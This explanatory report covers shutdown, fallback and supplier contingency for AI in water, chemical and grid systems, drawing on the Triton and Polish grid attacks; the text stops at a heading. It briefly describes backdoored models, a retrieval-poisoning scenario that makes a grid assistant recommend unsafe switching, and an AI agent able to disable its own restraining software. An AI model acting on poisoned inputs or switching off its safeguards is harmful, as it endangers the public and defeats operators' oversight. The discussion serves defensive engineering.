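# Layered protection for AI in critical infrastructure: shutdown, fallback service and supply-chain contingency

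## What shutdown, fallback and supply-chain contingency each do

Critical infrastructure provides services a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals, payments, transport and communications. Its operators have used automatic control for decades and are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) for forecasting, scheduling, fault-finding and, in some cases, control. AI systems can break, be compromised by an attacker or become unavailable when a supplier withdraws them. Operators limit the damage by shutting the system down, providing the service another way (fallback) and keeping a replacement ready (supply-chain contingency). Few AI failures in these sectors have been documented so far, so much of what engineers know about these protections comes from ordinary automation.

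A hypothetical case shows how shutdown, fallback and supply-chain contingency fit together. A town's waterworks pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir, from which it runs down to the houses. An AI system runs the pumps, mostly at night, when electricity is cheap. One evening the supplier sends an updated model. At two in the morning the reservoir's level sensor stops sending readings. The old model would have kept the last reading, but the new one treats the missing reading as zero and starts all three pumps, although the reservoir is nearly full. At 2.40 the rising water lifts a float switch near the rim, which cuts the current to the pumps through its own wire, without relying on a computer.

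That prevents a flood, but nothing is refilling the reservoir, which holds about a day's water. At 3.30 the duty operator arrives, switches the pumps to manual and runs one of them by a printed timetable, reading the level off a gauge. This works, though the electricity bill goes up and somebody has to be on site round the clock. The utility has kept the previous version of the model on its own server. Its engineers replay the night's data through that version, have it make suggestions to the operator for a week, and return control of the pumps to it on the ninth day.

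### The question each protection answers

Shutdown prevents further harm by stopping an automated system or removing its power to act. A person or another device, such as the float switch, can trigger it. A good shutdown ends in a safe state, the condition in which the stopped system does least harm. For the pumps, the safe state is standstill, but only for a day. For a hospital ventilator, standstill is not safe for even a few minutes, so any plan to switch it off must include something else to take over the breathing.

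To keep the service going while the automated system is out of use, the operator needs a fallback, which is a simpler or manual way of providing the same thing. It may be slower and more expensive. Its usefulness depends mainly on how soon it starts and how long it can last. The stored water gave the operator time to start the fallback, and whether it can continue into a second week depends on how many people know how to work the valves.

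Supply-chain contingency helps normal operation resume by preparing replacements for a supplier, model, software component or part that fails, proves compromised or disappears. How well it works depends on substitutability, which is how quickly and completely the replacement can take over. The old model on the utility's own server was an easy substitute, while a rival product that needed six months of fitting to the town's pipes would have been a poor one. Restoration, the return of a trusted automated system to normal service, came nine days after the stop, and most of that time went into establishing that the system could be trusted.

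Each protection also affects how useful the others are. A float switch can prevent a flood tonight, but without a manual timetable the taps will run dry tomorrow, and an operator who knows this may hesitate to stop anything. Engineers can test the replacement properly if the fallback can run for a month, but a fallback that lasts two days pushes them to reconnect whatever is available.

### Six failure modes

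The pump scheduler failed by taking a wrong action that was quickly and visibly harmful, and a device caught it. Other kinds of failure give the protections much less to detect and respond to.

In silent degradation, a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. For example, a new housing estate may change the town's water demand without anyone retraining the model. No water level crosses a limit, so no switch trips. A lending model can degrade in the same way if it keeps scoring applicants on patterns from an earlier economy.

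In a takeover, unlike an accident, an attacker can choose the moment and target the protections first. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes models with hidden backdoors, which pass the usual tests and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The target may be operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor or move physical equipment. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the industry group OT Cyber Coalition published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, reports that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and attack industrial controllers faster than older defences can keep up. This is testimony from people in the industry, not a measurement of how often such attacks happen.

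Loss of communication can cut the scheduler off from the pumps even when both are working properly. Many copies can fail simultaneously if the supplier sends a faulty update to four hundred waterworks on the same evening. A small utility could normally borrow an operator from its neighbour, but the neighbour would need that operator too that night. Withdrawal by a supplier can remove a model that is working well, because the supplier has gone bankrupt, dropped the product or obeyed a government order.

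| Failure mode | Shutdown | Fallback service | Supply-chain contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Stops the harm, if a person or device notices in time | Carries the service after the stop; does nothing about the harm itself | Does nothing on the night; later provides an earlier or corrected version |
| Silent degradation | Does nothing until someone notices | Does nothing until someone notices, though regular comparison with the manual method can expose the drift | An older version helps if the model has changed; it does nothing if the world has |
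| Takeover by an attacker | Stops the harm, if the stop works without the captured system | Works if the attacker cannot reach it | Provides clean software; does nothing if the replacement has the same hole |
| Loss of communication | A remote stop does nothing; a local one still works | Main protection: local control or operation by hand | A second link from another carrier |
| Simultaneous failure of many copies | Stops the harm but removes the service everywhere at once | Works if it does not share the fault and every site has staff | Helps if the replacement differs in kind; another copy does nothing |
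| Withdrawal by a supplier | Does nothing; the system has already gone | Carries the service while staff and stocks last | Main protection: a second supplier, or a model in the operator's own hands |

The three protections handle silent degradation worst of the failures in the table, because all of them depend on someone noticing the problem. The operator therefore needs a separate way to detect it, such as working out the pump timetable on paper once a month and comparing it with the model's. Even with faster failures, an alarm within a second helps little if approval to act takes an hour. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure for infrastructure is the whole time from the first unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, including checking the alarm, escalating it, getting approval and acting.

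### Defence in depth, and what defeats it

Nuclear engineers have long placed several protections one behind another, a practice called defence in depth. In the *Defense in Depth* published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front would meet another line behind it. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, spoke of "lines of defense". Their last line was a backup to the backup shutdown system, and it would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence failed. The NRC (2016) treats that passage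 as central to the practice ever since. The phrase "defence in depth" was first applied to civilian reactors in 1965.

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels of protection, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. At the first level, careful design and construction prevent faults. At the second, control systems detect and correct abnormal operation. At the third, engineered safety systems handle the accidents that the designers foresaw. At the fourth, further prepared measures limit severe accidents beyond those. At the fifth, emergency services outside the plant protect the public if radioactive material escapes. In 2024 the IAEA's advisory group still called defence in depth a fundamental principle for every type of nuclear installation.

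Some of the advisers' reasoning applies directly to the pumps. They put prevention first because a plant outside its normal state behaves less predictably, and measures taken then are less certain to work. They also hold that having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to operate without one of them. By that rule, the waterworks should take the AI system off the pumps when the last operator who can run them by hand retires, however good the float switch is.

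The five levels carry over less well to services that have no substitute, because their purpose is to keep radioactive material away from people, not to maintain supply. A reactor that has shut down safely has met that aim even though it no longer makes electricity, and other power stations usually make up the difference. But a town has one waterworks, so a fallback service matters as much as the shutdown.

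Layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail independently. If two protections each fail one time in ten, both will fail one time in a hundred if their failures are unconnected, but one time in ten if they always fail together. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several protections, or many copies of a system, at once. For example, if a waterworks keeps its main and spare pumps in the same cellar, one burst pipe can flood both. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, warns in a note to its definition that such failures make redundancy (having spares) less effective. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami disabled the instruments and controls of four reactors together. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* reproduces the lesson that defence in depth remains valid, but that its layers need enough independence and diversity that no single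 hazard can challenge them all at once.

With analogue equipment, engineers could assume that common causes of failure acted slowly, through corrosion or wear. The IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009) explains that in digital control, a design fault can sit unnoticed in every copy until an event triggers it, and then defeat spares that were meant to cover for one another. This takes both a shared fault and a trigger, and the failures count as concurrent if the next happens before anyone can repair the first. The invented waterworks had a fault (the model read a blank as zero) and a trigger (the sensor dropped out). Suppose the utility had saved money by replacing the float switch with a software check on the same sensor, and the check also read a blank as zero. It would have registered the reservoir as empty and let the pumps run.

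### What AI adds to older automation

An engineer can read the program of a conventional pump controller and find the line that turns a blank into a zero, but a large AI model has no such line. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists among the difficulties of generative AI (models that produce text, code or other content) interpreting how it processes its inputs and explaining its outputs. This opacity slows the protections, because operators take longer to see that an answer is wrong and, before restoration, can test the repaired model but cannot easily show that the fault has gone.

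Models also change often, and tests of one version are weaker evidence about the next. A plant that runs day and night has little time for testing, and Thapa and colleagues add that its operator may depend on a model that the vendor controls and the operator cannot inspect. They want the ability to return quickly to an earlier version. They also caution that a digital signature on a model shows where it came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that it behaves safely in a plant.

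*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by ARI, argues that only a handful of companies build the large models on which other sectors rely, so a weakness in one model can spread to whatever others have built on it. ARI is an advocacy group that wants the US government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, but the point about concentration does not depend on that goal. Concentration can undermine contingency plans, because a utility with contracts from two software firms may believe it has a backup and then find during an outage that both firms were reselling the same model.

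Staff also lose practice. People who used to run the pumps every day end up watching a screen, then the employer needs fewer of them, and the printed timetable goes unused. Of the changes AI brings, this one damages the fallback service most, and the damage builds gradually while the automated system is performing well.

### How a failure travels between sectors

Thapa and colleagues describe several new ways that shared models and software can let a failure spread. Software adds another connection between services that already depend on each other physically, as water pumps depend on the grid, so a manipulated demand forecast can disturb the dispatch of power stations and, in turn, the protective equipment on the lines. If a model that many operators share is compromised upstream, the compromise can reach all of them at once. AI meant to protect a system can also make a disturbance worse,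 for instance when two protective programs react to each other and amplify the swing they should have damped.

They also argue that physical failures spread over hours and leave operators time to respond, while failures that pass through AI may spread at the pace of the automation. This contrast fits water and transport better than power, since a grid can collapse in seconds without any AI involved.

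Their worked scenario concerns a grid operator that uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant draws on for its answers. Under stress, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator facing too many alarms accepts it. The action alters protection settings or dispatch assumptions and strains neighbouring systems, while other tools keep reusing the same false information. This can all happen without any single component failing.

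The CSIRO team kept 226 sources after screening. Of these, 157 concern the new capabilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, and 23 concern the spread of failures between systems. The team calls the evidence on this spread sparse and explains that such cascades are hard to observe. The routes are therefore plausible, but there is little record so far of failures spreading along them.

### Dependence in both directions

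*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in December, centres its case on how AI and infrastructure are coming to depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It also needs data centres, with power and water to run them, and telecommunications to carry its data. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the American Security Project, a policy group in Washington, also warns that a disruption at data centres could set off failures in other critical systems.

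If a grid operator's AI tools run in a data centre that draws on the same grid, a blackout can disable the tools for ending it. A backup generator at the data centre breaks this loop until its fuel runs out, and a control room that can work without the tools breaks it for longer.

Pendleton and colleagues also want protections in place before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changes become difficult and prohibitively expensive. They expect AI gradually to displace human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Researchers at RAND (2026), a US policy institute, likewise want policymakers to make resilience the central aim of AI policy instead of waiting to see what happens. They define resilience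 as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

The precedent is a good one, though it shows that late repair is costly without showing how much early protection would save. Because models change so fast, safeguards built around a particular model this year may not suit next year's. This objection barely applies to a float switch, a hand-operated valve or a contract clause that lets the operator keep the old version, which are also the safeguards that cost most to add once a plant has been built and staffed without them.

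### How far AI advises and how far it acts

These protections matter more where AI controls equipment than where it only makes suggestions, as it mostly did in 2024. Crichton and colleagues reviewed US government reports on the energy, water and financial sectors and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. They found only limited use of older kinds of AI there, partly because operators feared errors in critical equipment. AI was being considered for real-time control of energy infrastructure, with people still in the loop. Many of the reports were unclear about the type of AI involved, or about whether it was already in use or only proposed.

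Later sources describe quick adoption of AI but do not measure it. In June 2026, the American Security Project wrote that AI was being rapidly embedded either to carry out tasks without human oversight or to supply the main basis for federal decisions, which groups AI that acts with AI that advises. Lee (2026), who runs Dragos, which sells industrial security, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial adoption is outpacing security monitoring. ARI's examples from the energy sector are predictive maintenance, anomaly detection and energy management, most of which can leave the last step to a person. There seems to be no count for 2025 or 2026 that separates operators who let AI act from those who only take its advice.

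An AI that only advises can still control equipment in effect, because people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, a habit known as automation bias. The operator in the CSIRO scenario turned advice into a switching action by accepting it. Thapa and colleagues recommend building the separation into the system, so that the part that advises has no means of moving equipment. Even then, shutdown does less against an adviser than against a controller. Cutting the power stops a pump at once, but switching off an assistant leaves in place every setting that people have already changed on its advice, and someone has to find those settings and change them back.

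## Industrial plants and the separate emergency shutdown system

Refineries and chemical plants have an emergency shutdown system that is separate from the system that runs the process. It measures pressure, temperature or level and stops the plant when one of them passes a limit, whether the cause is a stuck valve or a harmful instruction from a tired operator or an AI model. A company can therefore add AI to such a plant without relying on the model's judgement to protect lives, provided that the AI has no access to the shutdown system.

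### The layers of protection in a process plant

A hypothetical steel reactor in which two liquids react and give off heat has the usual kinds of protection. An ordinary controller reads the temperature every second and adjusts a cooling-water valve to hold the temperature steady. If the pressure still climbs, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator can cut the feed.

If the operator misses the alarm, a safety instrumented system (SIS) acts instead. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* calls these parts sensors, logic solvers and final control elements. E&E News, an American energy news service, compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker because it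 acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

The last layer is mechanical. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure is strong enough to lift it. The valve contains no software, so no software fault or cyberattack can keep it closed. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, also counts dikes around dangerous materials and distance from people as physical barriers.

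### How a trip answers a harmful setting

Suppose the reactor runs at 10 bar, about ten times normal air pressure. The alarm sounds at 12 bar, the SIS acts at 14, and the relief valve opens at 16, the vessel's design limit. An AI optimiser sets the feed rate every five minutes to maximise output. After a catalyst change that is not in its training data, it raises the feed from 5 to 8 tonnes an hour, which produces heat faster than the cooling water can remove it.

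The ordinary controller should be the first safeguard. If the engineers have capped the feed at 6 tonnes an hour, the controller rejects the new value. But if they left the cap at 10 to give the optimiser room, the controller opens the feed valve and, as the temperature rises, opens the cooling valve all the way. The pressure rises with the temperature, and at 12 bar the alarm sounds. The operator has perhaps six minutes to set the feed back, but she spends them checking whether the new rate might be right.

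At 14 bar, the SIS's own sensors detect that the pressure has reached its limit. The logic cuts the current holding a separate shut-off valve open, and a spring closes the valve. The optimiser still sends the value 8 and the ordinary controller still holds its feed valve wide open, but no liquid gets through. Engineers call this a trip. Even after the pressure falls, the shut-off valve stays closed until somebody finds the cause and resets the SIS by hand. The reactor is then restarted at a feed rate that people have chosen. If the shut-off valve had jammed, the relief valve would have opened at 16 bar.

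When the AI only suggests the 8 tonnes, the operator has one more chance to refuse, but if she accepts, the same events follow. The trip also protects against settings based on bad advice that remain in place after staff switch off the AI.

A trip covers only what its designers chose to measure. An optimiser can slowly corrode the pipework or spoil the product without crossing a pressure limit. It can also reduce the safety margin without any device failing. To estimate how often a vessel will exceed its design pressure, engineers multiply how often the pressure reaches the trip limit by the chance that each remaining layer fails when needed. If the pressure reaches a trip limit of 14 bar once in ten years, and the SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred, the vessel is expected to exceed its design pressure once in 100,000 years. If an optimiser runs the reactor closer to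 the limit and reaches it every year, the estimate rises to once in 10,000 years, even though every safety device is as reliable as before. Jeffries and colleagues recommend this kind of study, called a layers of protection analysis, wherever a failure could seriously harm people or the environment.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and they do not when an intruder can disable the SIS and raise the pressure in the same attack.

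### The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a plant in Saudi Arabia using malicious software that researchers call Triton or Trisis. The attack did not involve AI. The controllers were Triconex models from Schneider Electric, a French company. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry, attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. In the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, US prosecutors accuse one of the institute's programmers, but this is an allegation in an indictment, not a court finding. E&E News identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea, while Jeffries and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had confidently identified the victim.

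In the first trip, on a Saturday in June, a safety controller shut down part of the complex although everything seemed to be working normally, and people looked for a broken part. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports a conference talk by Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later trip. He said that Schneider examined the controller, blamed a mechanical fault and missed the attack. Schneider disputes this and says that none of its staff were on site, that the customer sent the main processors to a laboratory in California, and that the loss of power had already cleared the memory that might have shown tampering. Either way, the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. If Schneider is right, switching the controller off also destroyed evidence that the engineers needed for a safe restart.

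Two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline at 7.43 pm on 4 August, according to E&E News. The engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or out in the plant. Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August, but the 4th was a Friday, which fits the weekend shift that E&E News describes. Investigators found that the intruders had compromised at least six controllers. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

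The controllers shut down the plant because they had detected an internal fault, not a danger in the process. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which reports the findings of the security firm FireEye, traces the shutdown to a failed check of the program code between redundant processors, which put the controllers into their safe state, as designed. According to the indictment, however, the conspirators wanted the safety system to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to work normally. Gutmanis judged that the company "got lucky". Malware with fewer bugs might have gone undetected until a real emergency, when the controllers would not have shut down the plant.

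The plant's layout was secure on paper, he said, but a badly configured buffer zone let the intruders pass from the office network to the control network. Jeffries and colleagues add that the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the rest. The remaining protection was a key-operated switch on each controller, which must be set to "program" before anyone can change the code. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in this mode.

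A key switch costs almost nothing, and nobody can turn it remotely. The FBI advises owners to audit the keys and to have an alarm appear on operators' screens whenever a switch is set to "program". It also advises putting safety systems on isolated networks and keeping the workstations that program them off every other network. This rules out running a cloud-hosted AI assistant on such a workstation. A plant that installed one, with a login that could change the safety logic, would be choosing to give up the separation that the Saudi plant lost through poor configuration.

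The FBI reports that after the August attack, the intruders got into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. This is a good reason to keep a copy of the emergency plan outside the company network.

### The cost of separation and of needless trips

A separate safety system requires buying some of the sensors, valves and logic twice, then testing the second set for years in which it may never have to act. It will also sometimes shut down a healthy plant. The August outage lasted more than a week. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at over $9 billion, or about $170 million a week. The actual loss was probably smaller, since only part of the complex stopped, but a manager who faced several such weeks of unnecessary shutdown would want looser limits on what triggers one. Restarting a plant is also dangerous. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15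 people, happened while operators were starting up a unit.

Designers reduce needless trips by installing several sensors and tripping the plant only when most of them agree. Suppose each pressure sensor, independently of the others, has a 1% chance of reading falsely high and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency. With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, the chance of a missed emergency falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a needless trip rises to about 2%. With three sensors, at least two of which must agree to trip the plant, both chances fall to about 0.03%, so the plant can reduce both kinds of error for the cost of the extra sensors.

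Voting does not help with a trip that nobody can explain. In June 2017 people mistook a real attack for a faulty controller, which gave the intruders two more months. Staff will make that mistake more often at a plant where false trips are common, so the objection is a good reason to improve sensors and investigate every unexplained trip, but not to do without the SIS.

To limit the cost of a stop, Jeffries and colleagues suggest adding enough layers, such as relief valves and simple relay circuits, that an owner can accept the risk of running the plant while engineers restore the SIS. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of the IAEA's advisers that having several layers does not justify operating without one of them. At the Saudi plant, following the suggestion would have meant running with safety controllers that nobody could trust and intruders still on the network, which looks much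 worse than losing a week of production.

### What nine security agencies advise about AI

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was the lead author, working with the Australian Signals Directorate and partners that include the British and German cyber security authorities. The four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether a plant needs it at all, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. The US National Security Agency, one of the partners, puts the second principle more bluntly in its summary, telling operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

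The agencies are mainly concerned with machine learning, large language models and AI agents. They say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", which is the job of an SIS. Their reason is that such systems may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible falsehoods.

For ordinary control, CISA and its partners say operators should "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but they do not call for a ban. Where AI only makes recommendations, operators should put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI rewrites control logic, safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state should trigger human intervention, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the invented reactor, any increase in feed above 10% could require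 the operator's approval.

The agencies also ask operators to compare the number of false alarms from a model with the number of real faults. If a real fault occurs on one day in a thousand and the model gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. The agencies warn that alarm errors distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime, so the AI, like the SIS, can cause needless stops.

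Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds in advance for switching to the non-AI system, and should add steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety procedures. These measures cover shutdown, fallback and replacement, but the agencies do not specify how long the fallback has to last.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant's network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing route back in. With this design, neither the AI nor an intruder who takes control of it can move a valve. An operator who wants AI to set the feed rate has to open a route back or run the model inside the plant's network. Either choice makes the plant depend more heavily on its safety instrumented system (SIS).

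Some industrial devices now come with AI built in. CISA and its partners tell operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features and where the models run, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection, which would help if the vendor later disappeared. They should also specify when they can disable AI features, and keep that control themselves.

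A small utility may get none of this. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) observe that smaller companies often lack the bargaining power to make providers adjust their products.

Staff who rely on AI lose practice at manual operation, so the agencies recommend training them to check its outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is wrong. The agencies set no schedule for practising manual operation, which is a weakness because someone who can spot a model's errors may still be unable to run the plant without it.

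Incident plans should include steps for both an attack on the AI and an ordinary failure of it. The agencies also want logs that record the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines. Because the controller's memory was lost in June 2017, it seems wise to keep these logs outside the machine whose actions they record.

### What is advice and what is law

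CISA and its partners say that all actions under their document are voluntary and that the document does not override existing legal duties. They also note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. In the electricity sector, Stewart and colleagues report no widespread regulation of AI and expect rules and standards to lag behind its adoption.

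Legal duties about the shutdown system itself come from older law that does not mention AI. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety management rule covers plants that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. They must inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems and relief devices, and follow a written procedure when they change the process technology. An AI optimiser that sets feed rates would probably count as such a change, while a tool that drafts maintenance reports probably would not. If so, a plant owner who ignored the 2025 guidance would still have to review the optimiser before connecting it.

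### The grid control room

A chemical reactor can stand idle for a month, but an electricity grid has to keep running, because generation must match consumption from second to second and cutting off every customer would itself be a disaster. Automatic relays do shut off parts of a grid. Some disconnect faulty lines, and others cut off blocks of customers when a power shortage lowers the frequency, which keeps the rest supplied. But operators cannot stop the whole grid while they look for a fault. Shutting down a faulty AI tool there therefore means removing its influence while people and older software keep running the grid.

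An AI tool is easiest to shut off where it only advises. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support that gives the Texas grid operator's staff real-time insights and recommendations. Staff can stop using such a tool in seconds if they have another forecast available.

The backup forecast will usually be worse than the AI's, and the control room has to prepare for that. Suppose, for illustration, that demand is 40,000 megawatts and the AI's forecast is normally within 1.5%, while a simpler one, based on the same hour last week, is within 3%. Switching to the simpler method doubles the likely error from 600 megawatts to 1,200, so the control room needs another 600 megawatts of generation standing by. The safe state for this grid is to keep running with a larger reserve, which has to be arranged beforehand because switching off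 the AI does not provide it.

Stewart and colleagues want safeguards to match the consequences of a failure. A good deal of automation is acceptable for customer energy reports. Autonomous protection, in which AI would decide to disconnect equipment, may need a hybrid design with fallback and manual conditions. Manual control is difficult here because protective equipment often has to act in a fraction of a second, before a person could take over. A conventional relay with fixed settings is a more realistic fallback for that first moment, and people can take charge afterwards.

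The Idaho team also describes a trend that could weaken manual operation of the grid as a whole. A data centre's demand depends on its computing work instead of the weather or the time of day. This leaves planners with a mix of choices too complicated for people to process, so they turn to AI. The team warns that this could condition people not to understand the system on which the AI depends. A control room with up-to-date paper procedures can still lose the staff who know when to depart from them.

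A utility's ability to shut off an AI system depends partly on who owns it. Stewart and colleagues list three ways in which AI reaches a utility. The company builds it, buys a product that contains it, or installs devices such as smart meters that run it at the edge of the network. A utility can disconnect a tool that it built and hosts. For a bought product, it may need the vendor's cooperation, and for thousands of devices in the field, it needs a way to disable the AI in all of them while keeping the meters running. Smaller companies also share tools. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for instance, built a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural electric cooperatives, which saves them from building their own but gives them a common supplier.

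Generators can run without minute-to-minute direction from the control room. When wind and solar farms in Poland lost their link to it, they kept running on local settings.

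## How Poland's wind and solar farms kept running without remote control

On 29 December 2025, attackers deliberately damaged control equipment across the Polish energy sector, and at least 30 wind and solar farms lost their remote link. The attackers also hit a manufacturer and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, during a spell of frost and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The damaged equipment was ordinary automation. The only AI in the report is a language model that CERT Polska thinks probably wrote most of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturer. The case still bears on AI because it shows how machines behave when they lose contact with the computer that normally directs them, whether that computer serves a human or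 an AI dispatcher.

### From the control room to the turbine

A wind turbine has its own controller, which turns the blades to suit the wind. On a solar farm, inverters convert the panels' direct current into alternating current and keep it synchronized with the grid. Cables carry the output to the grid connection point, a usually unstaffed substation where a transformer raises the voltage from 30 to 110 kilovolts.

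The regional grid operator monitors and controls the farm through this substation. Commands from the control room travel over a fixed or mobile link and through a small converter box to the remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller that carries them out and reports the substation's condition. Protection relays in the same building measure current and voltage and disconnect faulty equipment without waiting for a command. Visiting technicians can check the substation's status on a local computer screen.

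The attackers broke the middle of this chain. They corrupted or erased the RTUs' software, so that some restarted endlessly and others did not start at all. At every affected farm they reset the converter boxes and gave them unreachable addresses, and at some farms they also wiped the local computer. The control room at one end and the turbines and inverters at the other still worked.

The turbines kept generating power because they could run without the RTU. A command from the control room changes a setting, which stays in force until another command replaces it. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains that most industrial devices continue in their last known state when communication fails. If a turbine is limited to 2 megawatts when the connection fails at noon, it will still have that limit at midnight, and its controller will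 keep adjusting the blades to the wind. But the grid operator could not monitor or control the sites as intended, according to a CISA alert reprinted by Manufacturing Business Technology.

CERT Polska records two cases in which the attackers disabled local protection relays so thoroughly that the relays could not restart. It does not say whether other relays covered the same equipment. If none did, a farm was feeding the grid without the device that cuts off a short circuit, and under the IAEA advisers' rule it should have stopped until somebody replaced the relay.

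### How close Poland came to a power cut

Polish officials gave different accounts of the danger. On 13 January 2026 the government said the country had come "very close to a blackout", as Notes from Poland reported. Two days later, gov.pl's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) said there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences". In a written answer to parliament, Olszewski (2026), a secretary of state at the digital affairs ministry, ruled out a nationwide blackout but wrote that fully successful attacks could have interrupted electricity and heat for some customers in a limited area.

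CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have upset the stability of the national grid in that period. Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* reports a more worried view from Dragos, an industrial security firm that helped one of the victims. Dragos thought the sudden loss of so much generation could have shifted the grid's frequency enough to set off failures elsewhere, although it too considered local outages more likely than a national one. CERT Polska does not give the farms' capacity in megawatts, so outsiders cannot check its calculation, but its finding still deserves more weight because it concerns the actual conditions of those days. Several news reports said half a million people might have lost power, but that figure matches the number of heat customers at the large plant, so it is of little use in judging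 the risk from the farms.

It is also unclear whether the attackers tried to switch the farms off. In the talk *Cyberbezpieczeństwo infrastruktury krytycznej*, Szała (2026), a director of Mikronika, which made some of the ruined controllers, said the attackers had enough access to do so but did not. Dragos was less sure, because the sites had kept too few records to show whether anyone had attempted such a command. Local control would have been little help against a false shutdown command. It lets a farm keep running when no commands arrive, but a false one sent through a working RTU would have looked like any other command.

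The farms were easy to attack together because they were so alike. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes sites that were built on tight budgets, were often too small to fall under the rules for large power stations, and shared the same configuration. Having thirty separate farms protects against a broken gearbox at one of them, but not against a common-cause failure, where a single weakness affects them all.

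The few differences between sites gave some protection. Dragos thought that causing a power cut would have required different manual steps at each site, which the attackers had not prepared. CERT Polska also found that where a local computer had its own password instead of the usual one, the attackers failed to get in and the computer survived. An operator could set separate passwords at thirty sites in an afternoon.

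### What stopped the damage at the large heat plant

At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase the data on computers in the internal network. Protective software detected a program altering decoy files and stopped it, but the program had already started on more than 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed. This was an automatic shutdown, like the float switch at the waterworks, but it did not prevent all the damage. CERT Polska also found traces of permanent damage to the disks of a server that the attackers had targeted by another route. Customers kept their heating, according to ASIS International's account of the prime minister's briefing, *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid in December*.

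Szała's account is less flattering to the plant. He said its security systems had recorded an intrusion earlier in 2025, but nobody dealt with the warnings, and passwords stolen then still worked in November. He also said the attackers had enough authority to switch off the protective software but left it on. If so, the protection worked because the attackers overlooked it or didn't bother to disable it. This is why the float switch has its own wire. An AI agent with administrator rights over the software meant to restrain it could also switch that software off, and safety plans should not assume that it won't.

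### The second heat plant

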